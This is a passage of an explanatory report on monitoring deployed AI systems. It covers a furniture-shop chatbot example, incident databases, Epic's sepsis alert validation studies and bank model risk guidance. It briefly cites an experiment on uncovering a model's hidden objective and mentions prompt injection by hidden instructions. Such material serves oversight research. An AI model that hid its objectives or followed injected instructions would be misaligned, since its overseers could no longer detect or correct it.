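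The thresholds depend on a baseline. The shop can set its limit at 16 wrong answers only because it measured about 8 at launch. Participants asked whether organisations had established such baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Lowering the limit would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms. Banks use formal statistical tests to handle this tradeoff.

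### What gets in the way

Rao and colleagues found five obstacles that affect all six kinds of monitoring: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility between the organisations involved, the pace of change, weak incentives, and cost and staffing.

Software engineers have long monitored programs after launch, and their tools measure speed and crashes well but cover only a small part of what an advanced AI system needs. The rest is hard to standardise because which signals are useful depends on what the system is used for. The furniture shop learns a lot from how many customers come back, but that number would mean little for a system that summarises contracts. Often there is also no correct answer to compare with, or it arrives late and costs a lot to obtain. And because a language model can give different answers to the same question, one wrong answer does not show that anything has changed.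 Vendors already sell monitoring products for AI, but one participant asked whether anyone had assessed them.

The developer of the shop's model does not know how the shop uses it unless the shop tells them, and the shop cannot inspect the model or its training data. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded did so largely because they had samples of the training data, and the one team without samples failed. A deployer that rents a model usually has no samples either. The two companies could exchange more information, but activity logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Employees also sometimes use AI services through their personal accounts, and their employer cannot monitor a system it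 does not know about. Models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it.

The pace of change makes all this worse. Suppliers add features before their customers have worked out how to monitor them, and documentation goes out of date. Human review also fails to keep up with growth. Suppose a serious fault affects one in 10,000 of the shop's conversations, or about seven customers a week. Reviewers who read 400 conversations a week will come across it about once every 25 weeks. If traffic grows tenfold, the fault will affect about 70 customers a week, but the reviewers will still come across it only about once every 25 weeks. A second language model could read every conversation, but participants were unsure how to combine a model's judgements with those of people.

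#### Incentives

A company pays for monitoring now, but the benefit is often that it prevents a harm, or one that would have happened to somebody else. One participant said customers have no reason to pay for monitoring unless a supplier persuades them they need it. Others complained that developers and deployers face few requirements or incentives to worry about the people their systems affect, and that some "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Organisations also have little reason to disclose their incidents, because the information may be a trade secret or expose them to legal claims.

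Another participant complained of too much procedure. An organisation could take months to approve a study of how people use a system, even when the study was exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. The two complaints are compatible, because an organisation can require a lot of paperwork from its researchers and still have no duty to find out whether its system harms anyone.

Even an organisation that wants to monitor can choose its measures badly. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the head of customer service gets a bonus for fewer returning customers, the easiest way to earn it is to hide the contact button. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. Response times are easy to log, so a company may track them closely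 without checking whether the replies were true. Participants also questioned how far anyone should trust a company's checks on its own compliance.

#### Cost and staffing

Reading 400 conversations a week at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which is half of a full-time job and covers only one of the shop's six signals. Participants said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of the cost, and that AI agents are especially expensive to monitor on long tasks. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax" for agents, meaning a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, so that people can still monitor them.

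Funding for monitoring is of limited use if nobody knows what to look for. Participants found it hard to hire experts and train existing staff, which is consistent with the knowledge gaps in McKinsey's 2026 survey. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could have "blind spots and overconfidence". This may be worse than having no monitoring, since managers who see six positive indicators are less likely to ask what those indicators measure.

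### Monitoring against privacy

The furniture shop's reviewers see names, addresses and sometimes an illness that a customer gives as the reason for a return. The shop could remove personal details before anyone reads the conversations, but automatic detectors miss some sensitive material, and a reviewer may need a removed detail, such as the order date, to judge whether an answer was right. If the shop instead looked only at totals, it would see that complaints about returns had doubled, but not that the assistant was quoting the old policy.

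Anthropic's Clio, a tool that summarises how people use its models, works with totals of this kind. Rao and colleagues note that its makers describe a tradeoff between privacy and level of detail. Removing names is not always enough, because times and descriptions of activity can still identify a person, which is a more serious problem for a therapy app than for a furniture shop.

Checking for unfair effects makes the conflict worse. To compare groups of customers, the shop has to know which group each customer belongs to. It can see what language a customer writes in but not whether the customer is disabled, so it would have to collect that sensitive information to find out whether it was treating disabled customers badly. Rao and colleagues offer no solution. Some organisations publish only totals, while others keep detailed monitoring in-house and rely on other safeguards, and outsiders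 can check little in either case.

### Why participants kept returning to human factors

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' statements than of the team's findings from the literature, and the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other. Human factors also had the longest list of problems of any category. Participants wanted to know how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a system, and who the users are, because a tool for office workers carries different risks once children or doctors rely on it.

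The comparison is rough because the team counted individual statements from the workshops but counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt from the literature. Its search for papers on monitoring AI may also have missed older research on how people work with machines, which uses different terms for similar ideas. Still, people who run these systems would be the first to notice if the published methods did not cover their problems.

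Asking users directly is of limited help. Participants said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose that 10% of the shop's customers are dissatisfied, and that 20% of those answer the survey but only 1% of the satisfied ones do. Out of 10,000 customers, 200 dissatisfied and 90 satisfied ones reply, so the survey shows 69% dissatisfaction. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the survey figure rises only to 83%. A manager who is used to bad survey results could easily overlook the change. The count of returning customers is a better signal because it does not depend on customers choosing to fill in a form.

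### After the alarm

One complaint in the workshops concerned the last two columns of the shop's table. A participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked who could act on a finding. Others did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model rather than an ordinary security flaw. A separate expert roundtable in Athens in 2025 identified similar problems. According to The Future Society (2026), organisations detect incidents too late, accountability is fragmented, and the capacity to respond exists only on paper.

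Incident reports matter because they can warn other deployers, but the public records are patchy. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and has people review them. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, told a NIST workshop that it held 6,173 reports in May 2026. Several reports can describe the same event, and a 2025 article, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, put the number of incidents at 1,140. It also said that the OECD's mostly automated tracker was adding about 330 reports a month. Each database has its own criteria, so the totals are not comparable. Participants in the 2025 workshops also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which would never pick up the furniture shop's wrong return period. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, says that most incidents of harm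 go unreported, as the survey figures suggested.

McGregor explained part of the reluctance. Companies need records of accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but the same records raise questions of product liability. Security is commercially simpler because companies already work together against attackers. For example, the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can report malicious attacks in confidence. McGregor also argued that a count of harms means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles travelled for driverless cars. If the shop's daily complaints rise from 50 to 80 while its daily conversations rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the rate falls from 5 to 4 complaints per 1,000 conversations.

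Governments could fill some of the gaps. In *Position* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued that governments should collect data on how organisations use AI and connect it with data on incidents and effects. An international standard for incident reports is also in preparation. Its May 2026 draft listed 36 items of information, and Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, gave October 2027 as the target date. The standard covers near misses as well as actual harm, but leaves open who should report an incident, to whom, and when an incident is serious enough to report.

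NIST's own work since March 2026 has mostly concerned security and incidents. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. The proof gives a reason to monitor but doesn't provide a method. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop in May, proposes separating attacks on an AI system from harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. In the shop's case, a customer tricking the assistant with hidden instructions would be an attack, while the wrong return period would be a malfunction. An established security team may know how to handle attacks, but is less likely to have a procedure for harm from misuse or malfunction.

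The most practical guidance came in October 2026, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. An organisation should, for instance, decide in advance what counts as an incident and practise its response. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to those that deploy them. (It calls AI "super intelligence", the term that President Trump's administration has been promoting, as Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes.)

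A company like the furniture shop could use the five stages, but would still have to find its own signals and thresholds. In early December 2026, the news page of NIST's AI centre listed no follow-up to AI 800-4 giving guidelines on monitoring methods. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin from November, lists plans to update the agency's general guide to cybersecurity incidents and to work on collecting evidence, sharing information and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

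## A sepsis alert in American hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported from a large test that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital, and that about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

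Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Epic was well placed to supply one because 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used its software. Every 15 minutes, Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the software raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

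### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed the records of 27,697 adult patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

The researchers first measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it, using the standard statistic, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

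The AUC does not show how many patients a hospital would miss or how many false alarms its staff would get. These depend on the threshold, and the team used a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that setting the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The other numbers follow from these:

- The model caught 2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%.
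- The other 6,971 − 843 = 6,128 flagged stays were false alarms.
- The share of correct alerts, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%.

If the hospital had flagged 6,971 stays at random, about 463 of them would have been sepsis cases. The model found more than that, but fewer than twice as many.

Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged an average of about 22 new patients a day, of whom 19 did not have sepsis. It missed about five other patients a day who did. Clinicians could face far more than 22 checks a day, because a patient's score can cross the threshold many times. According to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who rechecked a patient every time the score crossed the threshold would have had to do 109 evaluations to find one person who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

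A clinician told MedCity News (2021) about a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The software flagged possible sepsis two or three times a day, and each time the nurses worried that they were failing him. STAT reports that in many places doctors learned to ignore the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

Even a correct alert is of little use if the patient is already being treated. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed, so about 680 patients were neither flagged nor treated in time. A warning could therefore have made a difference for roughly 870 patients. The model caught about a fifth of them, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

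### Epic's reply

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill inconsistently and that "clinicians miss sepsis". A model built this way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to the federal government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

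Jercich reports Epic's response in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that every hospital should tune the model before using it. Epic also said the model might have helped the 183 patients.

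A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it could only have added to the 1,709 missed cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because that statistic covers every possible threshold.

Epic's better argument is that its model outperforms an older checklist, whose criteria many patients meet for reasons unrelated to sepsis, such as pregnancy or labour. In *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, Epic says the model identified more patients correctly than the checklist did, with fewer alerts. A hospital that turned the model off and went back to the checklist might therefore have been worse off.

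There is also evidence that the alert helped in at least one place. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Patients got antibiotics faster and had better outcomes when the alert was in use. The alert went to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians. An inaccurate model can apparently still do some good if the right people receive its alerts and act on them.

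### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Both changes addressed the Michigan team's criticisms.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. At each health system, they looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

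| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of alerts that are correct | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site and every threshold. This time, the tests supported Epic's own AUC figures (0.83 to 0.86), which the new version matched or exceeded at three of the four sites and narrowly missed at Michigan.

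Most of the alerts were false because sepsis is rare. In every 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 163 (17%) of the 959 patients without sepsis, so only 25 of the 188 alerts (13%) were correct.

The last column of the table shows the share of sepsis cases that the researchers left out. These patients already had sepsis within their first hour but had no blood count result, which the model needs to give a reliable score that early. At Michigan they made up 30% of all cases. The alert could not have warned anyone about them in time, so at that threshold it would catch 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

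Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge a model by each patient's highest score. A nurse, however, has to judge each alert as it appears. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every score separately and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Depending on the site, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

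By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the original in two county emergency departments and found that it predicted sepsis poorly. Several other outside teams found the same. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, only 7% to 14% of the original's alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

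### What a hospital would have to test

Local validation means testing a system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. To test a sepsis alert, a hospital needs enough past patients with sepsis and enough without it. It can't assume that another hospital's results will apply, even within the same network. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine connected hospitals, in which the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

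The hospital then has to define sepsis and decide when it starts. If it uses the time of the first antibiotic order, it will tend to favour alerts for sepsis that doctors have already recognised. A clinical definition is better, but the one used in the 2026 study requires body-fluid cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

Each hospital then has to choose its own alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory's staff would have had more alerts to handle if they had used Michigan's threshold. The right setting also depends on who will respond, because a dedicated team can check 20 patients a day but a nurse with a full ward probably can't.

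The hospital therefore needs a response plan before it turns the alert on. The plan should say who sees the alert, how soon they examine the patient, and what they can order without waiting for a doctor. It can also limit repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

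A good plan for responding to alerts may matter as much as a good model. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality fell 18% after a New Jersey health system connected a different Epic score, for general deterioration, to its rapid response teams. That result came from the score and the teams together, so a hospital that bought only the score should not expect the same reduction.

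The best time for the first test is before launch, with the model running silently so that only researchers see its scores. Live alerts can affect the test's results, because a doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to classify the patient as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test the new model silently because they depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

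Finally, the hospital has to repeat the test, because drift can make the first result unreliable. For example, a new laboratory routine that delays blood counts would leave more patients without a usable score in their first hour.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) used a 2023 national survey to measure how common such tests are. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% tested them for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients.

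Newer figures look better, mostly because they are counted differently. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reports that 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The *Health Affairs* figures appear to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. On that stricter count, the share that tested for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored most or all of their models after launch.

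Few hospitals reported doing no tests at all. About 15% answered "don't know" when asked about testing for accuracy, which would leave only around 3% that answered "none". The respondent was usually the chief information officer, so a "don't know" suggests that nobody had told them whether the hospital's models worked.

Testing and monitoring of AI models differ sharply with a hospital's resources. The table shows what share of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 tested or monitored most or all of their models.

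| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Uses the market-leading records software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other records software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in health systems grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in the *Health Affairs* study, hospitals with higher margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test.

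But independent hospitals are also far less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of them did, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. About 22% of all independent hospitals therefore used predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of all hospitals in systems. The resource gap currently affects which hospitals have these tools as much as which have untested ones, but untested use will become the larger difference if small hospitals adopt AI faster than they learn to test it.

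The survey probably overstates how much local testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and nobody checked their answers. The question also covered tests on data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model only at the main campus. As the nine-hospital study showed, a result from the main campus may not hold at the smaller site. A "yes" also doesn't show how the outcome was defined, what threshold was used, or whether anyone acted on the findings.

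### The sector's own guidance

In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which sets standards for US healthcare organisations and accredits them, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. In September they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance with seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

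The guidance tells hospitals to ask a supplier how it validated a tool and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. It also tells them to check a tool more often if it influences clinical decisions, and to agree in the contract who will do the monitoring. A hospital that had asked Epic these questions in 2018 might have learned about the billing codes. But the guidance is deliberately general and sets no minimum number of cases, acceptable rate of false alerts or schedule for repeat tests, so two hospitals could both follow it and do very different amounts of work.

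More specific programmes followed in 2026. CHAI released detailed playbooks, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reported the first award in August. The patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its shared reporting network to problems with AI the same month, according to Taylor (2026) in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. In December the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

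Unlike an internal policy, certification gives outsiders something to check. But Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the Joint Commission's programme does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for checking whether its sepsis alert works, but patients and other hospitals still don't learn the result. It is also too early to know whether certified hospitals have fewer failures than others.

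### Can every hospital do this?

Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission designed its certification for small rural clinics as well as large health systems. A small hospital can make someone responsible for AI and write a response plan. Measuring accuracy is harder, mainly for reasons other than money.

If a rural hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and its model catches 12, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and by then Epic might have replaced the model. If only three of the 20 patients belonged to a particular group, the hospital could not meaningfully test the model for bias against that group. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural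 health in the United States*, a review, also names data volume and quality among the reasons rural evaluations are less robust.

If ten similar hospitals ran the same test and combined their results, they would have 200 cases, and the range would narrow to about 53–67%. The 2026 study shows that this is practical. Its four health systems used the same definition of sepsis and the same method of analysis, ran the test on their own records, and compared results without exchanging patient data. Shared testing also avoids much duplicated work. The original model was weak enough that a few good tests before its release could have warned hundreds of hospitals.

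The argument against relying on shared tests is that they can hide local differences. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, uses Epic's original model as its example of how testing a model on one population can make it falsely appear to work for another. Michigan and Emory could not have used a national average to choose their respective thresholds of 14 and 37.

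However, different organisations can do the two kinds of testing. A group of hospitals, or a body independent of the supplier (as banks require for their own models), could measure sensitivity and bias for each new version and publish the results by type of hospital. Each hospital would then run the model silently for a few weeks and count the alerts. This requires no confirmed sepsis cases, so even the smallest hospital can do it, and it shows whether staff could keep up with the alerts. Staff could review the few real cases by hand as they occur and report any that the alert missed to the group, which could pool one hospital's 20 cases with everyone else's.

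## How banks govern their models

Banks had formal programmes for governing their models long before language models existed. They use models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how much capital they need. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, was the main US standard until April 2026, when the regulators replaced it with a looser version that does not cover generative AI or agents.

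### From inventory to retirement

Suppose a bank builds a model that scores car loan applicants by how likely they are to default. Under SR 11-7, the bank should first enter it in an inventory of all its models, including those in development or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible for building and validating it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. A single list also lets the bank see which models depend on the same data and could fail together.

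The bank then decides how much scrutiny the model needs. The regulators set no tiers, but they expected more work on models whose failure would do more damage. Banks usually sort their models into three or four levels, which saves labour. If a bank has 400 models and each full validation takes one person six weeks, validating them all every year would take about 52 full-time staff. Validating the 40 most important models every year, another 120 every three years and the remaining 240 every six would take about 16. However, a model in the bottom tier may become important without anyone moving it up.

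The model then goes through independent validation by people who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in the result. For the car-loan model, they would check whether the past borrowers in its data resemble the bank's current applicants. They would change the inputs slightly to see whether the scores change sharply. They would also back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with actual defaults from a period the developers had not used.

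All this is part of what the regulators called "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, technical competence and enough influence that managers act on their findings. The model's users can't fill this role, because they rarely question results that suit them. A sales manager with a bonus for loan volume will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants, but probably not about one that accepts too many. The regulators suggested judging validators' influence by cases in which their work led the bank to change a model or its use. A bank whose validators have approved 200 models in a row without changes should therefore find out why.

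Validators can approve a model with conditions. If the car-loan data include very few self-employed people, they can approve the model for everyone else and have loan officers decide self-employed applicants' cases by hand. If the faults are too serious to fix, the bank should reject the model. When there is too little data to validate a model before its first use, the bank should tell users and senior managers, and limit the risk in other ways.

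Once the model is in use, the bank should review it at least once a year and compare its results with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. It should also study overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If loan officers overturn 300 refusals in a year and those borrowers default no more often than the ones the model accepted, the model is probably rejecting good customers. Doctors who learned to ignore Epic's sepsis alerts were also overriding a model, and a bank would have been expected to find out how often that happened and whether the staff were right.

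The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote least about retiring models. They say that before an adjusted model replaces the original, the bank should test both against real outcomes and check that the new one does better. If the bank buys a model, it should have a plan in case the supplier withdraws the product or goes out of business.

### Three lines of defence

Banks usually divide this work among three groups, which they call lines of defence. The first is the business unit that owns the model, here the car-loan department, which is responsible for the model's use and performance. The second is the risk-control staff, who arrange the validation, set limits and can restrict the model's use. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board. Auditors check that the other two groups have followed the bank's policy, for example that loan officers are deciding the self-employed cases by hand,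 but they do not validate the model again. SR 11-7 divides the roles in much the same way, though it doesn't use the phrase "three lines of defence".

The arrangement is meant to keep the car-loan department, which earns money from new loans, from having the last word on whether its own model is good enough. But all three groups work for the same bank, and a chief executive who wants the model launched can pressure each of them. Government examiners provide an outside check. They can read the validation reports, but a customer refused a loan by the model normally can't, so the regime makes banks much more accountable to their supervisors than to the public.

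### How banks measure drift

A car loan can take years to go bad, so a bank that waits for defaults will learn very late that its model has stopped working. Many banks therefore also watch the scores themselves, using the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now with the share when they built the model:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

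Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank expected 50% of applicants in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and now finds 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
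| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a fall in one band can't cancel out a rise in another. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher suggests the model may need rebuilding. The car-loan model's PSI of 0.063 would not trigger a warning.

These levels are rules of thumb that don't adjust for the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, the index would average nearly 0.1 even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 applicants, that average would be less than 0.001, so a reading of 0.063 would reflect a real shift.

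A shift below the warning level can also be expensive. If 1% of low-risk, 3% of medium-risk and 10% of high-risk borrowers default, and the bank lends to all of them, the change in the table raises the overall default rate from 3.4% to 4.3%, an increase of about a quarter.

A more serious limitation is that the index doesn't measure whether the model's forecasts are accurate. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate in every band but the same kinds of people keep applying. The shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, so the PSI is exactly zero, even though the model now predicts only half the defaults that occur. Banks need back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual defaults, to find this error, but they also need the index because it gives results sooner. A high PSI also doesn't show why the shares changed. The cause could be a new advertising campaign or a broken data feed.

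### Does the regime work?

There is little direct evidence that SR 11-7 reduced losses. The regulators issued it at the same time to the banks they supervised, which left no obvious comparison group, and banks seldom publish their model errors. Financial companies tend to rank highest in surveys of AI maturity, but those surveys rate processes, not losses.

The best-known failure came soon after the guidance, in 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives traded in London. The bank's own investigation found that its reviewers had approved a new risk model that January even though it ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. An error in a formula made the trades look less risky than they were. The case shows that a bank can have an independent review and still lack effective challenge. It is weaker evidence against SR 11-7 itself, because the guidance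 had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, and the reviewers approved the model despite knowing about the problem.

Bank Director's *Move Your Model Risk Management From Policy to Practice* (2016) reported that most banks were still struggling to apply the guidance five years after it was issued, starting with how to decide what counts as a model. Recruiting staff was another difficulty.

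Small banks objected in particular to validating their models every year. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require this of community banks, and *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the clarification as correcting earlier misinterpretations. The 2011 guidance called for a yearly *review*, which could simply confirm that the last validation still held. At least some of the burden therefore came from people thinking the guidance required more than it did. Such misreadings often lead to box-ticking, because a bank can more easily prove that it validated a model on time than that it validated the model well.

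Delay is harder to judge. Spending ten weeks validating a new fraud model that would save $200,000 a week costs the bank $2 million if the model is sound. If it is faulty, the same delay may prevent a much larger loss. A bank can calculate exactly what savings it gave up but can only guess at the losses it avoided, which probably makes the regime look worse than it is.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring, but it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer calls for a yearly review, and it allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model, within suitable limits, before validating it. It describes a model inventory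 as common industry practice, whereas the 2011 text said banks "should maintain" one.

The biggest change is that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the new guidance. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but the harm may already have occurred by then.

The United Kingdom took a stricter approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, published SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying models and sorting them into tiers, governance, development and use, independent validation, and reducing the remaining risk. Most of this would be familiar to an American bank, but the definitions and responsibilities differ.

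| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Methods that produce quantitative estimates | Complex methods that do so; not simple arithmetic or fixed rules | Methods with quantitative or qualitative output |
| Which banks | All those the two regulators supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models |
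| Review of models in use | At least yearly | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's tier |
| Who answers for the programme | The board, through senior managers | Clear roles, but no particular person | A named senior manager |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |

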